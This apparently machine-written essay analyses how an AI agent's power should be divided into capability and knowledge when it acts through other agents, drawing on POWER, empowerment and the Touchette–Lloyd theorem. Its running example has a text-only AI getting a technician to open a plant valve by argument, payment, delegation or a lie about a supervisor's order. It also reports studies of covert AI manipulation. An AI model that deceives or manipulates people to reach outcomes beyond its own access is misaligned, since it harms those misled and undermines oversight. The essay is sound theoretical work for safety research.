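# Influence through other agents and the division of power into capability and knowledge

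## The parts of an agent's power and the ways of acting through others

Power, in decision theory and in research on artificial intelligence (AI), is an agent's ability to bring about a range of outcomes. An agent is anything that has goals and chooses actions to pursue them, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. Analyses of power often divide it into what the agent can physically do, how accurate its picture of the world is, and what it values. This division works well enough for an agent that does everything itself, but it is harder to apply when the agent gets results by persuading, paying, deceiving or instructing another agent, who then does the work and supplies much of the knowledge needed for it. Influence through others here means bringing about an outcome by changing what another agent does, without acting on the outcome directly. It is unclear which part of an agent's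 power, if any, accounts for this influence.

### Power and its three components

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the definition precise by modelling the agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. A strategy fixes what the agent will do at every choice point, and each strategy yields a probability distribution over the outcomes, which decision theorists call a lottery. One position gives more power than another if it makes available every lottery that the other does and at least one more. Someone who can open a jammed door 90 per cent of the time has more power over the door than someone who can open it 60 per cent of the time, since the stronger person can match the weaker by sometimes not trying. Tarsney concedes that real positions can rarely be ranked this way, because most choices open some possibilities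 and close others, so neither position's set of lotteries contains the other's.

In everyday speech, "power" can also mean the ability to get what you want. Tarsney sets that meaning aside because it would make the amount of power an agent has depend on its goals. The value component (what the agent aims at) therefore differs from the other two components in that it determines which of the available lotteries the agent picks without adding any to the set.

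The other two components, capability and knowledge, do affect the set. Capability comes from the actions open to the agent and their effects, and knowledge comes from the accuracy of the agent's model of the world. Tarsney explains why knowledge counts as power. An agent that receives free information can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway, so the information never removes a lottery from the set. It often adds some, because the agent can now act differently depending on what it learns.

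Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) present a version of the same division in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They ask when a person, the principal, should delegate decisions to an AI system, and answer in stages that vary one factor at a time.

Herrmann and colleagues first consider a principal and an agent who share values and face the same problems but have different beliefs. Suppose the principal thinks two answers to a question are equally likely, and a bet on it pays 1 for the right answer and −1 for the wrong one. Her expected payoff is 0 if she chooses for herself. If she knows the agent will think the correct answer more likely, whichever it is, her expected payoff from letting it choose is 1. The whole gain comes from the agent's better beliefs. For her to hand over every possible decision, she must "totally trust" the agent: on learning that it expects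 some quantity to be at least *t*, she must come to expect at least *t* herself. When values can also differ, handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Once the principal learns what the agent believes and wants, she must agree with its preferences among acts. Handing over a narrower class of decisions requires much less.

The last part of an agent's power is reach. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and both open a box if its expected payoff is not negative. Alice has access to three boxes. One holds −6, 3 or 9, one holds −8, −4 or 12, and one holds −10, 2 or 3, with equal chances in each box. Bob has access to these and two more, one holding 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal chances and one always holding 5. Each person's score is the average loss from wrong decisions (money lost in opened boxes or missed in unopened ones) minus the average gain from right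 ones, so a lower score is better. Alice gets 2.56 − 2.67 = −0.11 and Bob gets 1.53 − 3.1 = −1.57. Alice should let Bob play for her because he has greater reach, even though he knows nothing she doesn't and reasons no better.

Herrmann and colleagues describe an agent's reach in three ways that are not equivalent. In their abstract it is "the acts it has available", in their introduction "what kinds of problems it can access and solve", and in the box example "the set of decision problems each can access". A stock of acts is close to the capability component. The word "solve" also involves knowledge, since an agent with a poor picture of the world will solve fewer problems with the same acts. The mathematics uses access alone, representing reach as a probability distribution over the problems that an agent will meet, with one distribution for the principal and another for the delegate.

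The paper's examples show more clearly than its definitions that reach includes manipulating other people. The paper lists "sophisticated manipulation techniques" among the options that an AI system may have and humans lack, and high-stakes automated negotiations among the situations such a system may set off. But the formal model does not represent the person being influenced. In the model, the agent accepts or rejects a gamble, the world is in some state, and a payoff follows, so a third party's beliefs and choices can be included only implicitly in the state or the payoff. The framework covers influence through others without isolating it, so it can't be cited as having shown that influence is a kind of capability.

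Once Bob plays on Alice's behalf, she collects from five boxes. Herrmann and colleagues do not address whether her reach is still three. The answer depends on the agent boundary, which is the choice of what counts as the agent and what counts as its environment, and in particular on whether a helper counts as part of the agent.

### What can change in the other agent

In economics, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) starts from the premise that preferences, technology and information drive behaviour. Anyone who wants to change behaviour can therefore alter the incentives, make the act easier, or supply information. The four ways of acting through others fit this scheme, though not perfectly.

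Persuasion changes another agent's beliefs or preferences by giving it reasons or information that it can assess. It can work even on an audience that reasons well. In the courtroom example that Kamenica reviews, a prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question. The judge sees every result, knows how the prosecutor chose the tests, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. The prosecutor can still raise the conviction rate by choosing the tests and witnesses well.

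Manipulation changes another agent's behaviour by deceiving it or by bypassing its assessment of reasons. This is a working definition, and philosophers have not agreed on a better one. The accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mostly treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and each has counterexamples. Nagging and guilt trips are hardly covert, for instance, and peer pressure need not create any false belief. The definition used here covers trickery and bypassing but excludes pressure. Emotional blackmail works by attaching a penalty to refusal, so it is closer to a trade with a threat in place of the offer.

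AI researchers also use these terms differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, and counts manipulation as a harmful subset of it. It uses "rational persuasion" for what this report calls persuasion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how to tell manipulation from legitimate influence in practice.

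Trade gets another agent to act by offering it something it wants in return. This changes the agent's incentives, but need not change its tastes or its beliefs about anything except the offer. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that manipulation perverts the way a person decides among options while leaving the options themselves alone. A trade does the reverse, adding an option without interfering with how the person decides.

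Delegation gets another agent to carry out a task on one's behalf by changing the instructions under which it works. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, require the delegator to transfer authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. They consider humans who delegate to AI agents, AI agents that delegate to each other, and AI agents that delegate to humans, as ride-hailing software already does when it assigns trips to drivers. Delegation requires some readiness to comply. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without deliberating. An instruction is enough inside that zone, but somebody had to create the zone with wages or training, so an order that works usually depends on an earlier trade or an earlier piece of engineering.

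In practice, agents mix these methods and can substitute one for another. *Paying and Persuading* (Luo, 2025) describes a manager who gains 2.5 if an employee joins the manager's favourite project. The employee wants to join whichever project fits best and believes there is only a one-in-six chance that the favourite is the best fit. The manager knows whether it is.

With information alone, the manager does best by announcing three-quarters of the time that the other project fits better and otherwise saying nothing. Silence then raises the employee's belief in the favourite to 2/3, which is just enough to persuade them, and the manager gets 5/8 on average. With payment alone, the manager must offer a bonus of 2 and gets 1/2 on average. The best plan combines the two: the manager announces half the time that the other project fits better, and otherwise says nothing and offers a bonus of 1,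 for an average of 3/4. A smaller bonus is enough because silence has already raised the employee's belief in the favourite.

That silence is persuasion only because the employee knows the rule behind it. If the manager had hidden the rule, the silence would be much closer to deceit.

### The valve

The running example is an AI agent that can only output text and whose goal is to get a valve opened in an industrial plant. It has no access to the valve or to the plant's controls. A technician on shift can reach the valve, and a second AI agent can operate it electronically. If no message arrives, the technician will almost certainly leave the valve shut. This is the technician's default behaviour, meaning what the technician would have done without the first agent's intervention.

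The text agent can get the valve opened in four ways. It can give the technician a sound argument that pressure is building up behind the valve and point to gauges the technician can read. It can lie and write that the shift supervisor has ordered the valve open. It can pay the technician, which changes the reward for turning the wheel but not the technician's opinion of the pressure. Or it can assign the job to the second AI agent, which complies because its operators set it up to take tasks from the first.

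Text alone can persuade people to give money, so the case is not far-fetched. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with canvassers from a British fundraising firm and found the AI systems more than three times as effective at raising real donations to Save the Children through written conversation. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and found that a model with a covert goal could change what people did as well as what they believed. However, neither team studied technicians who could lose their jobs, and making a donation is a smaller step than breaching plant procedure.

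Of the four routes, the argument seems to need knowledge of the plant, while the lie needs knowledge of the technician, including which supervisor's name will persuade them and what they won't bother to check. Payment needs money, which looks like a resource and so a form of capability, but the agent also has to know how much to offer. Assigning the job needs standing with the second agent, and Tomašev and colleagues add that AI delegators need good models of what their delegates can do. Yet in all four cases the agent itself acts in the same way, by sending characters down a wire.

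The experiments don't show whether AI's persuasive advantage comes from capability or knowledge. In attitude tests on British policy questions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems beat coached elite debaters by 4.1 percentage points. The systems averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once; before coaching, the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, the gap fell to zero. The ability to write fast is a capability, which suggests that the advantage came from capability. But the researchers say speed mattered because it let the systems give people more information, and that also requires knowledge.

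Influence through other agents could be a form of capability, a form of knowledge, or a separate component that exists only in the relation between agents. Alternatively, the open valve could count as part of the technician's power rather than the text agent's.

### Two meanings of "epistemic power"

"Epistemic power" can mean the power an agent has because its own beliefs are accurate, but social philosophers usually use the term differently. In *Celebrity, Democracy, and Epistemic Power*, Archer, Cawston and colleagues define it as the ability to influence what people think, believe and know, and to enable or disable other people's influence of that kind. In this sense, a teacher raises a pupil's epistemic power by praising the pupil's mathematics, and a politician lowers a newspaper's by getting it dismissed as fake news. *On Epistemic Domination* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, describes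 a closely related ability to control the flow of evidence. Kristie Dotson's 2014 definition, reproduced on Concept Cartography's *epistemic power* page, concerns social privilege in the production of knowledge.

Accuracy and sway over others can each exist without the other. Archer and colleagues give the example of a leading chemist who uses a professorial title to make public statements about cancer treatment, and whom people believe. An expert without an audience has accurate beliefs but no sway. In the valve case, the liar exercises power over what the technician believes by lying about the supervisor, but the lie doesn't make the liar's own beliefs more accurate. From here on, "epistemic power" means only the power that comes from the accuracy of an agent's own world model, which is the knowledge component. Using the social philosophers' sense would make influence epistemic by definition.

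### Markov decision processes, policies and entropy

Many formal measures of power use a standard model of choice over time, the Markov decision process. It specifies the states the world can be in, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the world got there. A policy is a rule that assigns each state either one action or probabilities for several. It corresponds to a strategy in Tarsney's trees.

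Entropy measures uncertainty. For possibilities with probabilities *p*, the entropy in bits is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely possibilities have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits.

In such a model of the valve, with invented numbers, the valve opens with probability 0.1 if the agent stays silent and 0.7 if it sends the argument. The entropy of the result is about 0.47 bits after silence and 0.88 bits after the argument, so the message makes the valve seven times as likely to open but also makes the technician harder to predict. The model represents the technician only by these two probabilities, not as an agent with beliefs or a policy.

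## How capability and knowledge separate for a lone agent, and why a helper mixes them

An agent that works alone can make the world more predictable in two ways. It can take an action that has the same effect in every situation, such as pulling a car's hand brake, or it can look at the situation first and act on what it sees. A theorem from control theory limits how much looking first can improve on acting blindly. For a lone agent, this theorem separates capability from knowledge about as cleanly as any formal result does, but only if no other agent does part of the work.

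### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

The theorem concerns a system that starts in a random state *X*, a controller that takes an action *C*, and the system's final state *X′*. The entropy reduction, Δ*H* = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X′*), is the number of bits by which uncertainty about the state falls. A blind (open-loop) controller chooses its action without regard to *X*, while a sighted (closed-loop) controller lets its action depend on *X*.

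Mutual information measures how closely the action tracks the state. It is *I*(*X*;*C*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*C*), where *H*(*X*|*C*) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains after seeing the action. A blind controller has mutual information 0. If a controller copies the first two bits of a random five-bit string into its action, the action reveals those two bits, so the mutual information is 2 bits.

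In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

Δ*H* ≤ Δ*H*<sub>blind</sub> + *I*(*X*;*C*)

where Δ*H*<sub>blind</sub>, the blind term, is the largest entropy reduction that any blind controller could achieve with the same actions. Each bit of information that a controller gathers can raise this ceiling by at most one bit.

The blind term can naturally be interpreted as capability because it depends only on the available actions and their effects, so better sensors don't change it. The mutual information can be interpreted as knowledge because it depends on the link between the state and what the controller does. In their longer 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd make a similar distinction between controllability, which concerns what the controller's actions can do to the system, and observability,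 which concerns the states its sensor can tell apart. They don't use the words "capability" and "knowledge", so the labels are an interpretation.

Their smallest example is a one-bit system whose controller can flip the bit or leave it alone. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, flipping it blindly doesn't change those odds, so the blind term is 0. A controller that sees the bit can flip it only when it is 1, which lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0 and uses exactly 1 bit of information. If the sensor is wrong a tenth of the time, the information and the entropy reduction both fall to 0.53 bits. All of the control in this example comes from knowledge. If the controller could also reset the bit to 0 regardless of its value, it could remove all the entropy blindly, and the sensor would add nothing.

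The proof starts with the occasions on which a sighted controller chose one particular action. On those occasions it did exactly what a blind controller would do if it always took that action and faced only those states, so it cannot have removed more entropy than the blind term allows. Averaging over all the actions gives *H*(*X′*|*C*) ≥ *H*(*X*|*C*) − Δ*H*<sub>blind</sub>. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so *H*(*X′*) ≥ *H*(*X′*|*C*), and the theorem follows by rearranging.

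The states in which a sighted controller takes a given action can be distributed very differently from the states overall. The blind term therefore has to be the maximum over every possible starting distribution, including ones that never occur. *Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, warns that the inequality fails if one uses the actual starting distribution instead.

A small example shows the failure. Suppose a system starts in one of two five-bit strings, neither of them 00000, with equal probability. If the controller enters the matching string, the system moves to 00000. If it enters anything else, the system jumps at random to one of the 31 strings other than 00000. A controller that sees the state uses 1 bit of information to remove the full 1 bit of entropy. The best blind controller guesses one of the two strings and ends with 3.48 bits, an increase of 2.48. Measured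 from the same start, one bit of knowledge therefore makes a difference of 3.48 bits. The theorem still holds because its blind term is 0, since a blind controller facing a single known string would enter it and leave the entropy unchanged.

### A five-bit guessing game

Another game from *Proof Explained* puts numbers on the two terms. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the output is 00000. Otherwise, the output is the computer's string. The player wants to minimize the output's entropy, and the starting entropy is 5 bits.

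A player who sees nothing should enter any string except 00000, say 11111. One time in 32 this matches, and the output is 00000 instead of 11111. The output is therefore 00000 with probability 2/32, never 11111, and each of the other 30 strings with probability 1/32. The entropy is (1/16 × 4) + (30/32 × 5), or about 4.94 bits, so the blind player has removed only about 0.06 bits.

A player who sees some of the bits can copy those and guess 1 for the rest:

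| Bits seen | Output entropy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 0 |

Knowledge accounts for nearly all of the drop in entropy in this game, but some bits lower it far more than others. The first bit seen lowers the entropy by 0.09 and the fifth by 2.83, about thirty times as much.

The theorem's blind term is much larger than 0.06 because it is a maximum over starting distributions. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, with equal chances, a player who always entered 11111 would always get 00000, which removes 1 bit without looking. A blind player can't remove more than that from any other starting distribution, so the blind term is 1. For the player who sees everything, the theorem gives 5 ≤ 1 + 5, which leaves 1 bit of slack.

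Someone who watches only the computer's strings and the outputs can use the theorem to infer a minimum for how much the player knows, though this bound is often weak. The player who sees four bits removes 2.17 bits of entropy, which proves that they have at least 1.17 bits of information, but they actually have 4. The observer can get a tighter bound by changing the test. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, that player is always right and removes all 4 bits of the starting entropy, which proves that they have at least 3 bits of information. The theorem sets an upper limit on the total and a lower limit on knowledge, but it does not divide an actual result into two shares that must add up to it.

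### An informed helper

Touchette and Lloyd leave systems with many interacting components to future work, and neither of their papers includes a second agent. The following derivation from their theorem is new and unpublished.

Suppose the player can neither see the computer's string nor reach the keyboard, but a helper can do both. The player can only choose whether to send the helper the word "go". If "go" arrives, the helper enters the string on the screen, and otherwise enters 11111 out of habit. The player sends "go" every time.

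The message is the same for all 32 strings, so it carries no information about which one the computer picked. But the helper always enters the matching string, so the output is always 00000 and its entropy falls from 5 bits to 0.

If we apply the theorem with the helper as part of the environment, the agent is the player alone, its action is the message, and the mutual information between that action and the string is 0. The action "go" sends every starting string to 00000, so a blind policy can remove all 5 bits. The blind term is therefore 5, and all of the reduction counts as capability. This case, with its well-informed, cooperative helper, is mathematically equivalent to an example in *Proof Explained* that has no helper, where one action turns every string into 00000 and all other actions do nothing.

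We can then apply it to the pair, treating the helper as part of the agent. The pair's action is the string that goes into the keyboard. That string always equals the computer's, so the mutual information is 5 bits. The rules linking keyboard to output are the same as in the original game, so the blind term is 1 again. At least 4 of the 5 bits must come from knowledge, and a blind pair facing the same random strings could have removed only 0.06 bits.

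| What counts as the agent | Its action | Blind term | Mutual information | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player, with the helper as environment | The message | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Player and helper together | The string entered | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Lone player who sees all five bits | The string entered | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The theorem is true in every row. In the first two rows, the same people press the same keys and only the agent boundary differs, and moving that boundary turns capability into knowledge. The last two rows are identical, so the theorem also gives the same result for a well-informed individual and an ignorant one with a well-informed assistant, once the assistant counts as part of the agent.

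We can also count the helper as part of the system under control. Suppose the helper remembers the string after entering it. At the start, the computer's string and the helper's memory together have 5 bits of uncertainty. At the end, the output is certainly 00000, but the memory still holds one of 32 strings, so the two together still have 5 bits of uncertainty and the entropy reduction is 0. Touchette and Lloyd's original proof uses the fact that entropy in a closed system is conserved, so we should expect a smaller reduction when we count everything the helper knows.

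The theorem does not distinguish a helper from the player's equipment. The helper seems to belong in the environment because they are a separate person. If a camera wired to the keyboard replaced the helper, and "go" switched it on, the probabilities would be the same, but most people would call the camera the player's equipment and say that the player's set-up reads the string. The cases differ in who owns the camera, whether the helper could refuse, and whose purposes each serves, and the theorem includes none of these factors. The valve case has the same structure if the text agent writes "open it if the gauge is in the red" and leaves the technician to read the gauge.

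In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, researchers have met the boundary problem even for agents with no helpers. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers systems that process their observations before choosing an action. A designer can treat that processing as part of the agent or as part of the environment. This choice changes the value function, which gives the reward an agent can expect from each state, and can also change the performance guarantees that theorists derive for the same problem.

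In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that any measurement of agency presupposes a choice of boundary between an agent and its surroundings. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of the person, who feels and acts through it, or as part of the surroundings. Their argument is philosophical, and they say that a formal proof is still to come. The helper game is a modest formal example of their claim for one quantity.

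A helper is harder than a stick to assign to either the agent or the environment because it has a policy of its own. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) notes that agents can extend their cognition into their surroundings and that agency can be spread across a social network, both of which make the boundary hard to draw. More sophisticated information measures don't remove this difficulty. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) proves that all the information exchanged between an agent and its environment divides exactly into plasticity, the environment's influence on the agent, and empowerment, the agent's influence on the environment. But this split holds for a given agent and environment. If we count the helper as part of the agent, the information passing between player and helper is no longer part of the exchange.

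Jiang responded by looking for an analysis that gives the same result wherever the agent's boundary is drawn. In the helper game, if only the string is measured, the output's entropy falls by 5 bits whether the helper is inside the agent or outside it. But the division between capability and knowledge changes depending on which side of the boundary the helper is on.

### When one bit unlocks many

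Even for a lone agent, adding up capability and knowledge can mislead. One can ask how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation makes possible, where optimisation is how well an agent can hit a target on request. To measure this, we give the agent a random goal, let it act, and calculate how much information the outcome provides about the goal. An agent that can steer a system into whichever of eight outcomes is requested performs 3 bits of optimisation by this measure.

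A natural conjecture is that observing *n* more bits adds at most *n* bits of optimisation. This holds in simple cases. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the agent's action differs from a coin flip and 0 otherwise. If the agent can't see the coin, the outcome is random whatever it does, which is 0 bits of optimisation. Seeing the coin lets it choose the outcome, which is 1 bit.

The conjecture is false, though. One counterexample is a channel that transmits a million-bit message only if the sender attaches the right 50-bit password. A sender who doesn't know the password has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of guessing it, so the channel carries about a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who has observed the password can transmit about a million bits, so 50 bits of observation multiply the sender's optimisation by roughly 2⁵⁰.

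Knowing a single bit can also matter a great deal. Suppose a channel transmits a 100-bit number only if its last binary digit matches a coin flip. A sender who can't see the coin gets about 50 bits through per attempt on average, while one who can see it gets 99.

All of this is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd, but their blind term can include effects that also depend on knowledge. Suppose the right password resets a million random bits to zero. The blind term covers every starting distribution, including one in which the password never changes and a blind controller happens always to enter it. The blind term is therefore already about a million bits, and nearly the whole effect counts as capability under the theorem, even for an agent that doesn't know the password. In practice, the agent needs both the reset and the password, and either is almost worthless without the other, so no share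 of the million bits can be attributed to the password alone.

Ordinary technical knowledge can have leverage similar to that of the lock's secret, though the lock may look contrived because somebody designed it to turn a short secret into a lot of access. Writing down which catalyst the Haber process needs takes very few bits, and anyone with a chemical plant can use them to make a great deal of fertiliser. One can fairly object that this is knowledge of how the world works, not of the state it is in, but the theorem's information term doesn't include that distinction.

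Helpers often work like locks. Suppose the guessing game has two helpers, and the player can send "go" to only one. One helper enters the string on the screen, and the other enters it with every bit flipped, which never matches. The player doesn't know which is which. Choosing at random gives 00000 a little over half the time and leaves an output entropy of 3.40 bits, a reduction of 1.60. If the player learns which helper is reliable, the reduction rises to 5 bits. One bit of knowledge about the helpers has added 3.40 bits of reduction, though the player still knows nothing about the string. The theorem allows this to be called pure capability, but that would be odd, since the player's improvement came entirely from learning something.

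### Goals and world models

An agent can also lower a system's entropy without getting what it wants. In their first paper, Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control but not the whole of it. In their one-bit example, the controller tries to set the system to 0. If its sensor is always wrong, it flips each 0 and leaves each 1, so the system always ends at 1. The mutual information and the entropy reduction are both one full bit, so the controller is perfect by the theorem's standard even though it never reaches its target.

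The opposite error is also possible. In the valve model, the text agent's argument made the valve more likely to open but raised the entropy of the result. On Touchette and Lloyd's measure, the message would count as a loss of control even though it had the effect its sender wanted.

A later extension of the theorem deals with this by replacing entropy with distance from a goal. The goal is a probability distribution over outcomes, and distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the actual distribution matches the goal and grows as they differ more. If the goal is to reach one particular outcome with certainty, the agent's loss is the average, over starting states, of −log₂ of its chance of success. The extension proves a bound much like the original one, apart from a correction term. An agent that meets its goal perfectly must have at least as many bits of mutual information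 as the loss of the best blind policy.

In a simple example, an agent has to go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it isn't, and the chance of rain is one half. The agent can also stay at home, but then it always fails. Because that failure is completely predictable, staying at home lowers entropy as far as possible without any knowledge of the weather, so the original theorem cannot show that a successful agent knows anything. Under the new measure, staying at home is useless. A blind agent can do no better than toss a coin over the umbrella, for a loss of 1 bit, so an agent that always gets it right must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather.

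The new measure gives a sharper result than the old one in the guessing game, but it does not solve the boundary problem of whose knowledge it was. Let the goal be an output of 00000 every time. If the helper is in the environment, the player can meet the goal blindly by sending "go", so the required knowledge is 0. If the helper is inside the agent, the best blind policy is to enter one of the 31 other strings at random. Its loss is (31/32) × log₂ 31, or 4.80 bits, and the pair must have at least that much information about the string.

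Mutual information captures only part of what we mean by knowledge. A player who sees the whole string but always enters it with every bit reversed has 5 bits of mutual information, yet never changes the output. This player has perfect information about the state but fails to use it, perhaps because they misunderstand the rules. A world model in the usual sense includes the rules, because its purpose is to predict the effects of the agent's actions.

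Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure knowledge of the rules directly. They point out that Touchette and Lloyd's theorem covers only entropy reduction in a single step, and they study agents that collect reward over many steps. Suppose an environment has *n* states and *m* actions, and an observer starts with no idea how the actions work. The observer gains exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits about the environment by learning which policy is best for some reward. This is because *mⁿ* policies assign one action to each state, and by symmetry each is best in an equal share of the possible environments. The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

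This quantity also depends on the boundary. With 32 states and 32 possible strings to enter, it is 160 bits. If the agent instead chooses between two messages to a helper, it is 32 bits, even if the agent can see the state. With fewer actions to choose from, a good policy can reveal less, no matter how much the helper must know to carry out the messages.

Harwood and colleagues require only that the agent be optimal for one reward, and such an agent need not have a complete model. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be recovered from the agent's policy. The model has to be more accurate as the goals become more complex or the agent performs better. For an agent that works through a helper, the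 environment includes the helper, so the agent has to predict how the helper will respond to each message and what will follow. It can do this without knowing which string is on the screen, provided it knows that the helper will read the string.

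## The view that influence is a capability

In the guessing game, the player's one-word message counted as pure capability so long as the informed helper was treated as part of the environment. There is a good case that this is the right answer, rather than an artifact of how the helper was classified. On this view, an agent that can get a valve opened by writing to a technician has the capability to open the valve, just as an agent with a robot arm does.

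### The case for the view

Sending a message is an action. In their causal analysis of agency, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list verbal actions alongside physical ones among the options open to most humans. What any action achieves depends on how the rest of the world, including other people, responds. If writing to the technician leads to an open valve nine times out of ten, the text agent has an action that opens the valve that often. The same conclusion follows from Tarsney's definition of power, since a lottery over outcomes is the same whether or not it depends on a technician's decision.

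The obvious objection, that a message needs somebody's cooperation whereas an arm works by itself, is wrong about arms. A robot arm needs electricity, so it depends on power station workers turning up for their shifts. A driver who crosses a junction on a green light depends on the drivers facing red to stop, and it would be strange to conclude that the driver can't cross the junction. If an ability stopped being a capability whenever other people could frustrate it, hardly anyone living in a city would have any capabilities.

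Researchers who measure power already rely on examples of this kind. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) illustrate power with the saying "money is power". In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) say that their measure applies in the same way to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium. Of these, only the sugar is useful without anyone else's help. Money does very little until somebody accepts it, so anyone who excludes influence from capability will have trouble counting wealth as a capability.

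A machine could replace the technician, just as a camera could replace the helper in the guessing game. Suppose the plant installs a motor that is controlled by typed commands and fails just as often as the technician did. Someone who denies that the text agent had a capability when it relied on the technician must say that it gained one when the motor was installed, even though it can't bring about anything it couldn't before.

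### POWER and empowerment

Two well-known formal measures build this view into their mathematics. Turner and colleagues define POWER for an agent in a Markov decision process. In a slightly simplified notation, the POWER of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E<sub>*R*</sub>[*V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R* is a reward function, which represents one possible goal, and E<sub>*R*</sub> is the average over a chosen distribution of goals. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent would expect if it started from *s* and acted perfectly. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for starting in *s*, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

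Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, which the agent can never leave, has a POWER of 1/2, since that is the average reward there. If the agent can either stay where it is forever or move to one other state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

Empowerment leaves goals out. Salge and colleagues define it as

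𝔈 = max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A*;*S′*)

where *A* is the agent's action, *S′* is what its sensors register afterwards, and the maximum covers every way of choosing actions at random. This is the channel capacity from actions to later observations. It treats the world as a telephone line and asks how many bits the agent could send to its own future senses. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results that the agent can reach and tell apart.

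Neither formula has a term for other agents. They come in through the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. If a second agent follows a policy π and chooses an action *b* after seeing the first agent's action *a*, then

*P*(*s′*|*s*,*a*) = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> π(*b*|*s*,*a*) *P*(*s′*|*s*,*a*,*b*)

The sum runs over everything the second agent might do. It combines the effects of the technician's beliefs, wages and opinion of the supervisor into a single probability that the valve opens. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a formula of this kind to measure the empowerment of a human who shares an environment with a robot. In that version, both act at the same time, so the robot responds to the state but not to the human's latest action.

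One of their examples shows how much the other agent's policy can matter. A human has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. Under one policy, the robot lets the human reach any goal. Under the other, it blocks all four goals and gives the human a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. The human's empowerment is 3.70 bits with the helpful robot and 9 bits with the switchboard, though the human's own abilities are the same in both cases.

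The example also shows a problem with empowerment. The measure counts control over anything, so the robot that blocks every goal scores higher than the one that allows them. A chatbot that could get its users to type any sentence would have many bits of influence but might still be unable to get a valve opened.

### Obedience, indifference and defiance

Suppose an agent can send a person one of two messages, "open the valve" or "leave it shut". The person follows the message with probability 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise. To find the agent's empowerment, assume that it sends each message half the time, which by symmetry is the best choice. The valve is then equally likely to end up open or shut, so its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing which message the agent sent reduces the entropy to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The agent's empowerment is the difference, about 0.53 bits.

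If the person complies with probability 0.5, the message provides no information about the valve and the empowerment is 0. If the person complies with probability 0.1, the remaining uncertainty is again 0.47 bits, so the empowerment is 0.53 bits.

To calculate POWER for the same case, we assume that the valve stays in its final position and that the rewards for open and shut are independent random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The better position is then worth 2/3 on average and the worse one 1/3. If the person complies nine times in ten, the agent's expected reward is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63.

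| Chance that the person complies | Empowerment in bits | POWER | Average reward if the agent always asks for what it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Both measures give the defiant person in the last row the same score as the mostly obedient person in the second row. This makes some sense, because an agent that knows the person is contrary can ask for the opposite of what it wants. The agent needs the person's behaviour to depend reliably on the message, in either direction.

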